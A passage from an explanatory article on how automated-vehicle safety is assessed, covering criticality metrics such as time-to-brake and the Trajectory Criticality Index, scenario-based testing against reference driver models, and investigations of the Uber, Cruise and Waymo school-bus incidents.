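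Time-to-brake is the time left before the driver has to brake as hard as possible. Braking that hard until the closing speed *u* is zero takes *u*²/(2*μg*) of the gap. The car can cover the rest of the gap before it starts to brake, and dividing that distance by *u* gives the formula. The robotaxi braked at only 6 m/s², which gave it a time-to-brake of 0.5 seconds. It responded after 0.4 seconds, 0.1 seconds early, so at a closing speed of 6 m/s it had 0.6 metres to spare.

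Required deceleration rises while the driver does nothing. By the time the robotaxi responded, the gap was 3.6 metres and the required deceleration had risen from 3 to 5 m/s². If the leading car is braking, its deceleration must be added to the required value. A brake threat number of 1 or more means that braking alone can no longer prevent the collision.

Post-encroachment time applies to road users whose paths cross. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car passes through the same spot 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It can be calculated only after the encounter is over. It can also hide an emergency, because a driver who brakes hard for the pedestrian, almost stops and then drives on may reach the spot several seconds later, which looks like a comfortable margin.

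### The same time-to-collision, but different danger

In a slow approach, a car is 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second. In a fast approach, it is 60 metres behind and closing at 30 metres per second. Both have a time-to-collision of two seconds.

| With friction 0.8 | Slow approach | Fast approach |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 2 s | 2 s |
| Time-to-brake | 1.7 s | 0.1 s |
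| Required deceleration | 1.25 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| Brake threat number | 0.16 | 0.96 |

In the slow approach, the driver could look away for a second and still avoid a collision by braking moderately. In the fast approach, the driver has to brake almost immediately, using nearly all the tyres' grip. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, time-to-brake would still be 1.4 seconds in the slow approach, but −1.8 seconds in the fast one. The negative value means that the last chance to avoid the collision by braking had passed 1.8 seconds earlier.

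The comparison changes if the driver swerves instead of braking, because moving two metres sideways at the limit of dry grip takes about 0.7 seconds in both approaches. That leaves the driver about 1.3 seconds before it is too late to swerve (the time-to-steer). At high speed, a driver can therefore still swerve when it is too late to brake, but only if the next lane is free, which the simple formula does not take into account.

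The metrics in the table also do not measure how severe the collision would be. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a 2022 review by Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, cites Hans Joksch's rule that the probability of a death is (*Δv*/31.74)⁴, where *Δv* is the change in a car's speed during the impact, in metres per second. If the two cars weigh the same and neither brakes, *Δv* is half the closing speed. The probability is then about 1 in 26,000 for the slow approach and 1 in 20 for the fast one.

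### Refuting a metric with pairs of scenes

Nobody can observe the true probability of a crash in a single scene, so it is hard to prove that a metric measures danger correctly and easier to show that it doesn't. Junietz requires a metric to rise whenever a crash becomes more likely, whatever the type of crash. He then compares pairs of scenes in which one is obviously more dangerous, and a metric fails if it rates both the same.

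| Pair | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Cornering | A gentle curve | A sharper curve at the same speed |
| Overtaking a lorry at 140 km/h | 1 metre between the vehicles | 0.1 metres between them |
| Approaching a traffic jam | One of two lanes blocked | Both lanes blocked |

Each of the usual metrics fails to distinguish the two scenarios in at least one pair. When a car overtakes a lorry, time-to-collision and time-to-brake are infinite at a distance of either a metre or ten centimetres, because the vehicles are not on a collision course. Required deceleration and the brake threat number fail for the same reason. In the traffic jam, all four depend only on the vehicle straight ahead, so a second blocked lane does not change them. Time headway and post-encroachment time fail the cornering pair because they ignore the edge of the road. Hard-braking records can also miss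 the danger of passing too close to a lorry, since the driver may never brake.

An analyst who uses several metrics together overlooks fewer dangerous scenes but gets more false alarms. Combining metrics doesn't help with the traffic jam, because none of them accounts for the second lane.

A metric that fails a pair can still be useful. The brake threat number fails as a general measure of danger, but Junietz concedes that it may give acceptable results on motorways, where most crashes happen between vehicles in the same lane.

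Passing all three pairs is only weak evidence for a metric, because the pairs test obvious differences. They cannot show whether a given score on a curve represents the same danger as that score behind a lorry. Junietz therefore adds a second check. An analyst estimates a crash rate from the scores of human drivers and compares it with the known rate. If the two clearly disagree, either the metric or its settings are wrong. This check cannot be done for an automated system before launch, when developers need it most, because the system's crash rate is not yet known. A metric that works for human drivers may also not work for automated systems.

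### The Trajectory Criticality Index

Junietz designed the Trajectory Criticality Index (TCI) to pass these tests. It is based on a search for the least demanding way out of a scene. If even that would be difficult, the scene is critical.

1. It takes one scene from a recording, together with the paths that the other vehicles actually followed over the next two seconds.
2. It tries out trajectories for the car, varying the acceleration forwards and sideways in steps of 0.2 seconds. The search starts from several manoeuvres, including braking, swerving to either side and whatever the driver really did, because there may be more than one good escape.
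3. For each step of a trajectory, it calculates three scores between 0 (undemanding) and 1 (no escape). They cover the use of tyre grip, the time left to react and the steering precision needed.
4. It combines the three scores into one.
5. It rates each trajectory by its most demanding step and chooses the trajectory with the lowest rating. That rating is the TCI.

The grip score *C*(a) is the acceleration divided by *μg*. The reaction score is 1 − *t*/2, where *t* is the time-to-brake in seconds, and is zero when *t* is 2 or more. If the best escape is a swerve, the computer repeats the search using the longer of the time-to-brake and the time-to-steer.

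The precision score depends on how long a small steering error would take to cause a collision. For a car beside a lorry, that time is the distance between them divided by the speed at which the car would drift sideways. Junietz assumes an error of 1.4 degrees. At 140 km/h, the driver would have about one second to correct it if the lorry were a metre away, and a tenth of a second if it were ten centimetres away. He admits that the angle is arbitrary, but he chose it so that a driver in a motorway lane at 130 km/h would have four seconds to correct the error, which he considers non-critical.

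The larger of the reaction and precision scores becomes *C*(t), and the total is

*C* = *C*(a) + *C*(t) − *C*(a)*C*(t).

If an escape uses half the available grip and leaves 1.2 seconds to react, the two scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and the total is 0.7. The total is 1 whenever either score is 1. The index rates a trajectory by its worst step. An earlier version, which Westhofen and colleagues reproduce, adds up the demands of all the steps, so several easy moments can offset one that is nearly impossible.

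The TCI passes all three pairs, which is expected because Junietz developed it with them in mind. On the curves, it rises from about 10% to 13%. In the traffic jam, it is much higher when both lanes are blocked, while time-to-brake is the same in both cases. But it fluctuates from one moment to the next, probably because the search sometimes misses the best trajectory.

Junietz also applied the index to drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways, each observed over 420 metres. Only 103 scored above 10%, and the highest score was 38%. In each of the four highest-scoring cases, a driver approached a slower vehicle and changed lanes instead of braking hard. Recorded positions don't show what a driver intended, so the index overstates the danger if these drivers had planned the lane change well in advance.

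The TCI uses the real paths of the other vehicles, so it ignores what they might have done instead. If someone drives 15 metres behind a lorry at 90 km/h, a headway of 0.6 seconds, the short gap adds nothing to the TCI unless the lorry brakes during the recording. Junietz argues that habitual tailgaters will eventually meet a braking vehicle and score badly, and that predicting how often lorries brake would require a model that nobody has calibrated. This is reasonable for a fleet that drives millions of kilometres, but the TCI is a poor way to judge a single trip, because the vehicle ahead may never brake.

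### Which metric suits which purpose?

Westhofen and colleagues first identify what engineers want to use a metric for, such as triggering an emergency brake, searching recordings for dangerous scenes or evaluating a test. They then compare the needs of each task with the properties of the metrics. These properties include sensitivity, the share of critical situations that a metric flags, and specificity, the share of uncritical situations that it leaves unflagged.

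The review's online supplement has entries for 43 metrics. The ratings below come from its current version, *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026).

| Metric | Suitable situations | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Car following | High | Low |
| Time-to-collision | Predicted paths that overlap for some time | Medium | High |
| Time-to-brake | The same | High | High for human drivers, medium for automated cars |
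| Required deceleration | Predicted paths that intersect | High | Medium |
| Post-encroachment time | Any area that two road users both cross | Medium | High |
| Worst time-to-collision | Predicted paths that overlap for some time | Almost maximal | Low |

Time-to-collision works well when one car follows another. It is quick to calculate, so an emergency braking system can use it while the car is moving. An analyst can also use it to search a large set of motorway recordings, though the search will miss some dangerous scenes.

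Time-to-collision is much less useful at intersections, because a simple model rarely predicts that two cars heading for the same crossing point will reach it at exactly the same moment. If one is due half a second after the other, the model predicts no collision and time-to-collision is infinite. Post-encroachment time suits these encounters better, and a predicted version can be calculated while they are still happening. Another option is to count the required acceleration only if both cars are due at the crossing point at nearly the same time.

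Worst time-to-collision is the shortest time in which two vehicles could collide if each moved in any physically possible way. Two cars side by side on a motorway nearly always get a bad score, because either could suddenly swerve. The metric is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it works well as a first filter for recordings because it flags almost every scene that could be dangerous. An analyst can then use a stricter metric to discard the harmless ones.

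The advice to choose a metric by its purpose, and to combine several when the scenes vary, seems sound. The individual ratings are less certain, because many are expert judgements and the supplement lists no empirical analysis for several metrics, including the brake threat number.

### How often the metrics agree

Differences between metrics would matter less if the metrics usually picked out the same scenes. Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) tested this for NHTSA in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*. They compared 33 metrics, some in several variants, in a simple situation where one vehicle follows another on a straight road. The data came from German motorway traffic and from track tests with near-crashes and collisions.

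The metrics have different units, so the team compared rankings. For pairs of moments in the data, they checked which moment each metric ranked as riskier. An agreement of 1 means two metrics always ranked the moments the same way, and 0 means they never did. The average over all pairs of metrics was 0.65, which is low given that two unrelated rankings without ties would score about 0.5.

Even small changes in assumptions had a large effect. Ordinary time-to-collision assumes both cars keep their speeds, and a modified version assumes they keep their accelerations. The agreement between the two was only 0.67.

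Time headway and time-to-collision measure different things, so some disagreement between them is expected. But a company that can choose among dozens of metrics may well find one that makes its cars look good. Singh and colleagues also warn against accepting a new metric only because its results look plausible on some dataset, which is how researchers often justify one. They don't recommend any metric.

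### Thresholds and SAE J3237

Classifying an interaction as dangerous from its score requires a threshold, and the thresholds in use are largely conventions. The supplement by Westhofen lists values of 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds for time-to-collision. For required deceleration, researchers have used 3.4 m/s² to classify scenarios and 6 m/s² for emergency braking. Drivers can be fined for headways below 0.9 seconds in Germany and 0.4 seconds in Austria.

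When the cut-in began, its time-to-collision of one second was critical by the 1.5-second threshold, but its required deceleration of 3 m/s² was below the threshold for a critical scenario. The required deceleration rose above that threshold a fraction of a second later, only because the robotaxi had not yet braked.

SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (J3237), a recommended practice published in August 2025, standardises metrics for how well an automated system drives, but not their thresholds. It explains the metrics' uses and alternatives, and cites evidence of a link with safety outcomes where there is any. Developers and outside evaluators can use the metrics for single test scenarios or add them up over a period of driving on the road.

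J3237 sets no values for thresholds or other assumptions and doesn't describe how to apply the metrics in practice. For now, users have to choose the values, although SAE International expects that regulators, industry or researchers may supply them later. Leaving the values open is understandable because a suitable threshold depends on the road, the speed and the weather. But two companies could both follow J3237 and publish results that can't be compared. A published score is of little use to outsiders unless the company also publishes the threshold and the assumed friction and reaction time.

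One way to set thresholds is to observe how people drive, which gives the thresholds some basis in real traffic. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, published a best practice that compares how automated cars and human drivers behave, partly to judge how predictable the cars are. But a car that keeps the same short headways as the drivers around it is predictable and still unsafe, while an unusually cautious car may be safe even though few people drive that way.

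### Human drivers, machines and fault

The same score can represent different levels of danger for a human driver and an automated vehicle. In experiments that Junietz cites, human drivers had a median reaction time of 0.86 seconds in emergency braking. The cut-in left 0.6 seconds before maximum braking became necessary, so a driver with that reaction time would have hit the other car at nearly 5 metres per second. The robotaxi responded sooner and did not need maximum braking. An attentive person might have seen the other car drifting over and braked earlier, but the formula does not account for this.

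Two automated cars might pass even closer without anything having gone wrong. Suppose they exchange their plans and cross an intersection 0.8 seconds apart. Between human drivers, such a small gap often means that somebody misjudged the situation or was lucky. But the automated cars may both have planned it, and counting it as a near-crash would then exaggerate the danger. Accepting smaller gaps for automated cars is also risky, because if both cars relied on the same faulty map, 0.8 seconds would leave them little time to recover.

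Most criticality scores also don't depend on who was at fault. The robotaxi's headway of 0.4 seconds would be too short under the German rule, but the other driver created it by pulling in. The headway, time-to-collision and required deceleration would all have been the same if the robotaxi had changed lanes to 6 metres behind a slower car. A high rate of critical scenes could therefore mean that a fleet drives badly or that the people driving around it do.

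Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the company Mobileye, is a partial exception. It defines minimum distances ahead and to the side, and counts a situation as dangerous when a car is too close in both directions at once. A car that follows the rules should not be responsible for a collision, provided the assumptions behind them hold. Westhofen and colleagues point out that the rules don't cover errors in the car's perception or some cases involving braking, slopes and changing road surfaces. A car that is never responsible for a collision is also not necessarily safe to ride in, because other drivers can still hit it.

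## What does passing a set of test scenarios establish?

Criticality scores describe encounters that have already happened. In scenario-based testing, engineers set up the encounter and test how the system responds. A pass shows that one version of the system handled those cases under the test conditions. Whether it shows more depends on how the testers chose the cases, what they counted as a pass and how closely the test resembled a real road.

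### From a description to a test

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so that a computer or a track crew can run it. For the earlier cut-in, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Example |
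|---|---|
| Functional | On a dry city street, a slower car from the next lane pulls in close ahead of the robotaxi |
| Logical | Robotaxi's speed 8–20 m/s, other car's speed 5–15 m/s, gap 3–30 m, sideways speed 0.5–2 m/s, other car's braking afterwards 0–5 m/s² |
| Concrete | 15 m/s, 9 m/s, 6 m, 1 m/s, no braking |

With ten values for each of the five parameters, this logical scenario contains 100,000 concrete ones. At ten minutes per run, a track crew working day and night would need almost two years to test them all. Testers therefore run most cases in simulation, where many computers can share the work. They run a smaller number on a track, with dummies and soft targets in place of people and cars, partly to check the simulation. On public roads, they have to wait for a cut-in to happen.

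PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, used these three levels to test a system for motorway driving. The European SUNRISE project has since developed a Safety Assurance Framework for the whole process, described in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Testers create scenarios, assign each one to simulation, a test track or the road, then run them and evaluate the results. The developer or authority then makes a decision, and monitoring continues once the cars are in service.

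### Where scenarios come from

Experts create some scenarios by using traffic rules and the system's design to work out what could go wrong. Others come from crash files and recorded traffic, and each of these sources lacks something the other has.

Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, combined ten years of US police crash files with a study in which volunteers drove about 34 million miles in cars fitted with cameras and radar. The police files cover fatal crashes but don't show how the vehicles moved from moment to moment. The recordings show this, but they contain only about 2,000 crashes, none of them fatal. Turning at an intersection, the paper's example, accounts for 27.3% of the vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes, 13.3% of those in fatal crashes and 12.7% of the recorded near-crashes. Testers who based their scenarios on non-fatal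 crashes would therefore give turns about twice as much weight as testers who used fatal ones.

The police files lack speeds and accelerations, so Ali and colleagues take them from the recordings, in which software found more than 2.1 million turns. This is practical but may make the tests too mild, because people who crashed while turning may have been driving faster than those who turned safely.

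Organisations keep the results in scenario databases such as StreetWise and SafetyPool. Most cover one region or country and have their own format. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a common interface that SUNRISE built so that testers can search several databases at once. Searching more databases doesn't guarantee usable scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a file can follow the standard format and still describe two vehicles driving through each other.

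### What counts as a pass

The simplest criterion is that no collision occurs. The robotaxi passes the cut-in scenario by this criterion, with 0.6 metres to spare. A stricter criterion also requires a safety margin, and the robotaxi would fail almost any such criterion because its headway fell below a tenth of a second. But no driver could have kept a comfortable margin after another car had pulled in that close. Testers therefore often compare the system with a reference driver model, which simulates a competent human driver in the same scenario.

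UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, uses this idea. It requires the system to avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex describes two driver models for judging which collisions are preventable in cut-ins and two other types of scenario.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, explain how the first model, the "competent and careful" driver, handles a cut-in:

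1. The model ignores the other car while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once the car leaves that zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time-to-collision is under two seconds.
4. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the other car in the example takes half a second to get from the edge of that zone to the lane marking. The modelled driver then starts to brake 0.65 seconds after the car crosses the marking, when only 2.1 metres of the gap remain, and hits the car at about 5 metres per second. To avoid the collision, the modelled driver would have needed a gap of about 8 metres. The collision therefore counts as unpreventable under this model, even though the robotaxi avoided it.

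A paragraph elsewhere in the same regulation leads to the opposite verdict. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) turns it into a simpler model, in which the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. The car then needs only 5.1 metres to match the other car's speed, so it avoids the collision.

The regulation's second driver model uses fuzzy logic, in which danger is a matter of degree. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a situation looks risky and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

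Olleja and colleagues tested both of the annex's models on 38 real cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash. They replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with the model's. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and it crashed in three cases. The second braked much earlier, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The comparison slightly favours the human drivers, since the sample included only those who had avoided a crash. But just three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so this selection explains little of the difference.

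A system can pass despite collisions that attentive people would avoid if the driver model used as the standard brakes late, and passing may require more than people can do if the model brakes very early. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a way to base the standard on expert assessors' ratings of how well people drive, but researchers have so far tried it only for following distances on motorways.

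### Waymo's NIEON model

Waymo compares its cars with a stricter model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). This modelled driver is never drunk or tired and always looks at the danger, which no real person manages. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain that the model's response time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up, from the first surprising movement to the point where the conflict is clear. The model then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without a swerve to either side.

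In the cut-in, NIEON would need about 3 metres to brake to the other car's speed, so it would avoid a collision if it began to brake within half a second of that car crossing the lane marking.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes Waymo's criterion, which compares the system's collisions and injury-causing collisions with those of a reference model called NIEON. Waymo can make the criterion stricter by shortening the model's response time, so readers need to know a reference model's settings to judge what it means for a system to beat it.

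### Replaying the fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its taxis operate. The study used 72 of the 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. The rest lacked records, took place on unsuitable roads, or involved no vehicle that a Waymo car could replace.

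An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the results or why. The Waymo team then replaced one driver at a time with its software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the driver who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. In 39, it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react to that move.

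Because the Waymo car obeys the speed limit, if it replaced a speeding driver, it might reach the intersection a few seconds later and miss the other car by luck. The team therefore adjusted the Waymo car's starting point so that the two would still collide if neither reacted. The other driver never braked or swerved in the simulation, which made the test harder. The team ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

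| Role of the Waymo car | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Waymo's later crash record fits this result, since front-to-rear collisions have fallen less than any other type.

The perfect score as initiator shows only that the software stops at red lights, stays in its lane and waits for a gap before turning in situations where these particular drivers did not. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of such crashes, by the rule of three the true failure rate could be almost 6%.

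All 72 cases are also failures by human drivers. A sober, attentive person in the same position would have avoided many of them, and police recorded many of the drivers as impaired. More importantly, the set contains no situation that people handle easily and an automated system might not, such as following a police officer's hand signals. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may cause its own kinds of crashes and that people may drive differently around it.

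The replay also leaves out most of the surrounding traffic, because police reports seldom describe it. A lorry that blocked the view in the real crash could be missing from the simulation. The simulated sensors always perform at an average level, though real sensors sometimes perform worse. The true speeds and positions are uncertain, but each crash has only one reconstruction, apart from some variation in traffic-light timing. Some collisions were avoided so narrowly that a small error could have reversed the outcome.

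The NIEON comparison addresses one of these weaknesses, the poor driving of the original responders. In their follow-up, Scanlon and colleagues examined the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo car had to brake hard or swerve. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The difference of two collisions could easily be due to chance, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed, mainly because it responded earlier.

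NIEON takes over only when the emergency begins, so it starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software has chosen. In another 20 cases the software had prevented the collision earlier, for instance by slowing down when a car edged into the intersection. The comparison therefore doesn't test the behaviour that prevented most of the collisions. A system that often got into emergencies could still handle them better than NIEON.

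### How the choice of scenarios changes the result

Suppose the robotaxi always responds to a cut-in after 0.4 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At the speeds in the example, it avoids a collision whenever the gap is more than 5.4 metres. If testers spread the gaps evenly between 3 and 30 metres, it passes 91% of the tests. With gaps between 3 and 10 metres it passes 66%, and with gaps between 6 and 30 metres it passes all of them. The car is equally safe in all three sets, so a pass rate has no fixed relation to a crash rate unless the testers weight each case by how often it occurs in traffic.

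Coverage is the share of the situations a system will meet that a set of scenarios represents. Measuring it requires a count of those situations, which nobody has. De Gelder and colleagues review the proposed measures. Some have no upper limit, so a tester can't tell when to stop. Others are percentages that reach 100% only with infinite data. A third group can reach 100%, but only because somebody has listed the required situations beforehand, so a situation missing from the list doesn't lower the score.

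Some coverage measures check each parameter separately. With three parameters of ten values each, ten well-chosen tests can include every value once and score 100%. But they cover only ten of the 1,000 combinations, and the danger may arise only when certain values occur together, such as a small gap with hard braking.

Testers can limit the task by testing only what is reasonably foreseeable. De Gelder and colleagues describe a method that fits a statistical distribution to recorded cut-ins, finds the range that contains 99% of it, and counts that range as reasonably foreseeable. This makes the boundary explicit, but if a fleet met 10,000 cut-ins a day, about 100 of them would fall outside the range. The method also treats the parameters of a cut-in as independent, although drivers probably accept smaller gaps when the speeds are similar.

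### Unknown scenarios

The standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can test the known hazardous ones and correct the system. They can't write tests for the unknown ones, so they have to look for them by driving, randomly varying simulations and analysing how the system might fail. For example, a list of single-car scenarios could easily have included a dark traffic light, but not the surge in remote requests during the San Francisco power cut.

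Developers can estimate how much their collection of scenarios is missing. If new recordings keep producing new kinds of scenario, the collection is incomplete. A standard statistical method, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual encounters and 50 kinds have appeared only once, that chance is about 0.5%. The estimate depends on how finely analysts divide encounters into kinds, and it doesn't show how dangerous the missing kinds are.

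### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulated pass is useful only if the system would also pass on a real road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two kinds of error. A simulation that is easier than reality creates false confidence. For example, the system might detect a simulated pedestrian with unusually sharp outlines sooner than a real one in a dark coat. Faults in the simulation create false alarms, and engineers waste time correcting failures that would never occur on the road.

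Both errors happen in practice. Failures found in simulation sometimes recur only partly on physical vehicles, and different simulators can give different results for the same system. Testers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment, even using a real car that reacts to virtual traffic. But a test that pairs a real car with an unrealistic virtual pedestrian may still give the wrong result.

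Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. In 76% of them, researchers tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, reported measures of more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even these don't establish which differences change a test result. A simulated camera image can look wrong to a person without affecting the software, while a small error in the simulated brakes could turn a near miss into a collision. The most direct check is to run the same concrete scenarios on a track and in simulation and compare the verdicts, but a track crew can't safely reproduce the most severe crashes.

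### Track tests designed for driver assistance

Track tests avoid some of these problems, and safety-rating organisations already have many for features such as automatic emergency braking. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, all from Waymo, argue that these tests are poorly suited to automated driving. They tried several of the hardest ones on a Waymo car.

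In one test, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The Waymo car detected the dummy before it was hidden and slowed down, so the emergency never arose. The car also slowed for the parked cars and a nearby intersection. To make it keep the required speed, the team blocked its view with more vehicles, put objects under them, covered the road signs, and deleted a side road and a stop sign from its map. In a cut-in test from the US regulator NHTSA, the team reduced the gap from 7.5 to 3 metres. The car avoided contact in every run, with and without the changes.

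Schnelle and colleagues conclude that passing the unmodified tests could create false confidence, since the car may never have had to make an emergency manoeuvre. The tests would also represent fairly mild collisions between cars, because the moving platform under the soft target can't repeatedly brake harder than about 0.5 g. A developer could also influence the result through the map it prepares for the track.

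This is a good argument against using the tests to rank automated systems, because a test that every system passes can't distinguish between them. It is a weaker argument against using the tests as a minimum requirement, because Autoware.Universe, with its eight missing competencies, might well fail some of them. Slowing down early is also a good way to protect a child, and a test of the whole system should give credit for it. Waymo prefers its own programme of thousands of scenarios, mostly in simulation, but outsiders can't repeat those tests without the company's software.

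### Finding faults and comparing versions

Scenario tests work best for narrow questions. If a system repeatedly stops for a dummy at 50 km/h in daylight, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, the developer has found a fault before it endangers anyone, and can replay the case until the cause is clear. One realistic failure is often more informative than many passes, because it disproves a claim that the passes could only support.

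Testers can also compare software versions quickly, because each version can face the same cases. Some parts of the software and the simulator behave slightly differently from run to run, so testers need to repeat each case. This variation mattered little in the Chandler study, where none of the five repetitions changed a collision into a near miss or the reverse.

A fixed set of tests loses value if developers adjust the software until it passes. Scanlon and colleagues warn about this for the small Chandler set. Developers can reduce the problem by reserving some scenarios for the final check.

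Suppose a new version passes 90 cases that the old one failed, but fails 40 that the old one passed. Its pass rate has improved, and the developer can examine the 40 new failures the same day, long before a crash rate could show any change. If most of them involve pedestrians at night, it would be reasonable to hold back the release despite the higher pass rate.

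## What can be learned from investigating one incident?

Investigators start from something that has gone wrong on a public road and work backwards to its causes. They can learn little from one incident about how often such events happen, but they can find a fault that hasn't yet caused a crash and that testers, who choose their scenarios in advance, didn't think to look for.

### From the log to the cause

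Two American federal agencies investigate automated cars. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can force a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and issues non-binding recommendations.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, illustrates what data investigators need. The agency asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. It also asked for a rendering, synchronised with the video, that shows the car's planned path, the paths it predicted for other road users, and the speed of each. An investigator can use this material to build a timeline and find where the failure began. A car that never detected a bus may look the same to a bystander as one that detected the bus but expected it to move off.

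The investigators then work out what a different action would have changed and look for causes outside the car. NHTSA asked about the remote staff who advise the cars, every relevant design change since March 2020, and how Waymo decides to ground its fleet. Nearly all of this evidence belongs to the company under investigation. A company that withholds it risks daily fines that can add up to about $139 million.

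### The Uber death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its final report of November 2019.

| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg while driving at 44 mph, and classified her as a vehicle |
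| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed its classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 s | Recognised the danger, but held back its response for one second |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |
| 0 s | Hit her at about 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't recognize that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. When the car first detected her, it had about four seconds before it needed to brake, according to the time-to-brake formula with braking at 7 m/s².

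The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Uber kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two operators to one.

Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. An analyst who had only those numbers would probably have worried about rear-end collisions.

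### The second movement of the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the system had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Moving out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side collision, but here the pedestrian was under the car. An attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and checked before driving on. A count of pedestrian injuries would have been the same if the car had not moved again, although that movement was the part of the crash that Cruise's software caused.

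The investigations also found that Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff played a video to officials without describing that part aloud, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct. California suspended the company's driverless permits within the month. Cruise recalled 950 cars, agreed in 2024 to a $1.5 million civil penalty, and later that year admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A false report like this can also distort crash rates until an investigator compares it with the video.

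### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on a single media report of the incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened already.

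Waymo explained the mechanism two months later in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car waiting at a school bus could then drive on because the system had determined that it was in the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 cars by 17 November and filed the recall in December.

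The correction did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The result was the same as in the autumn, but this time a human error contributed to it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

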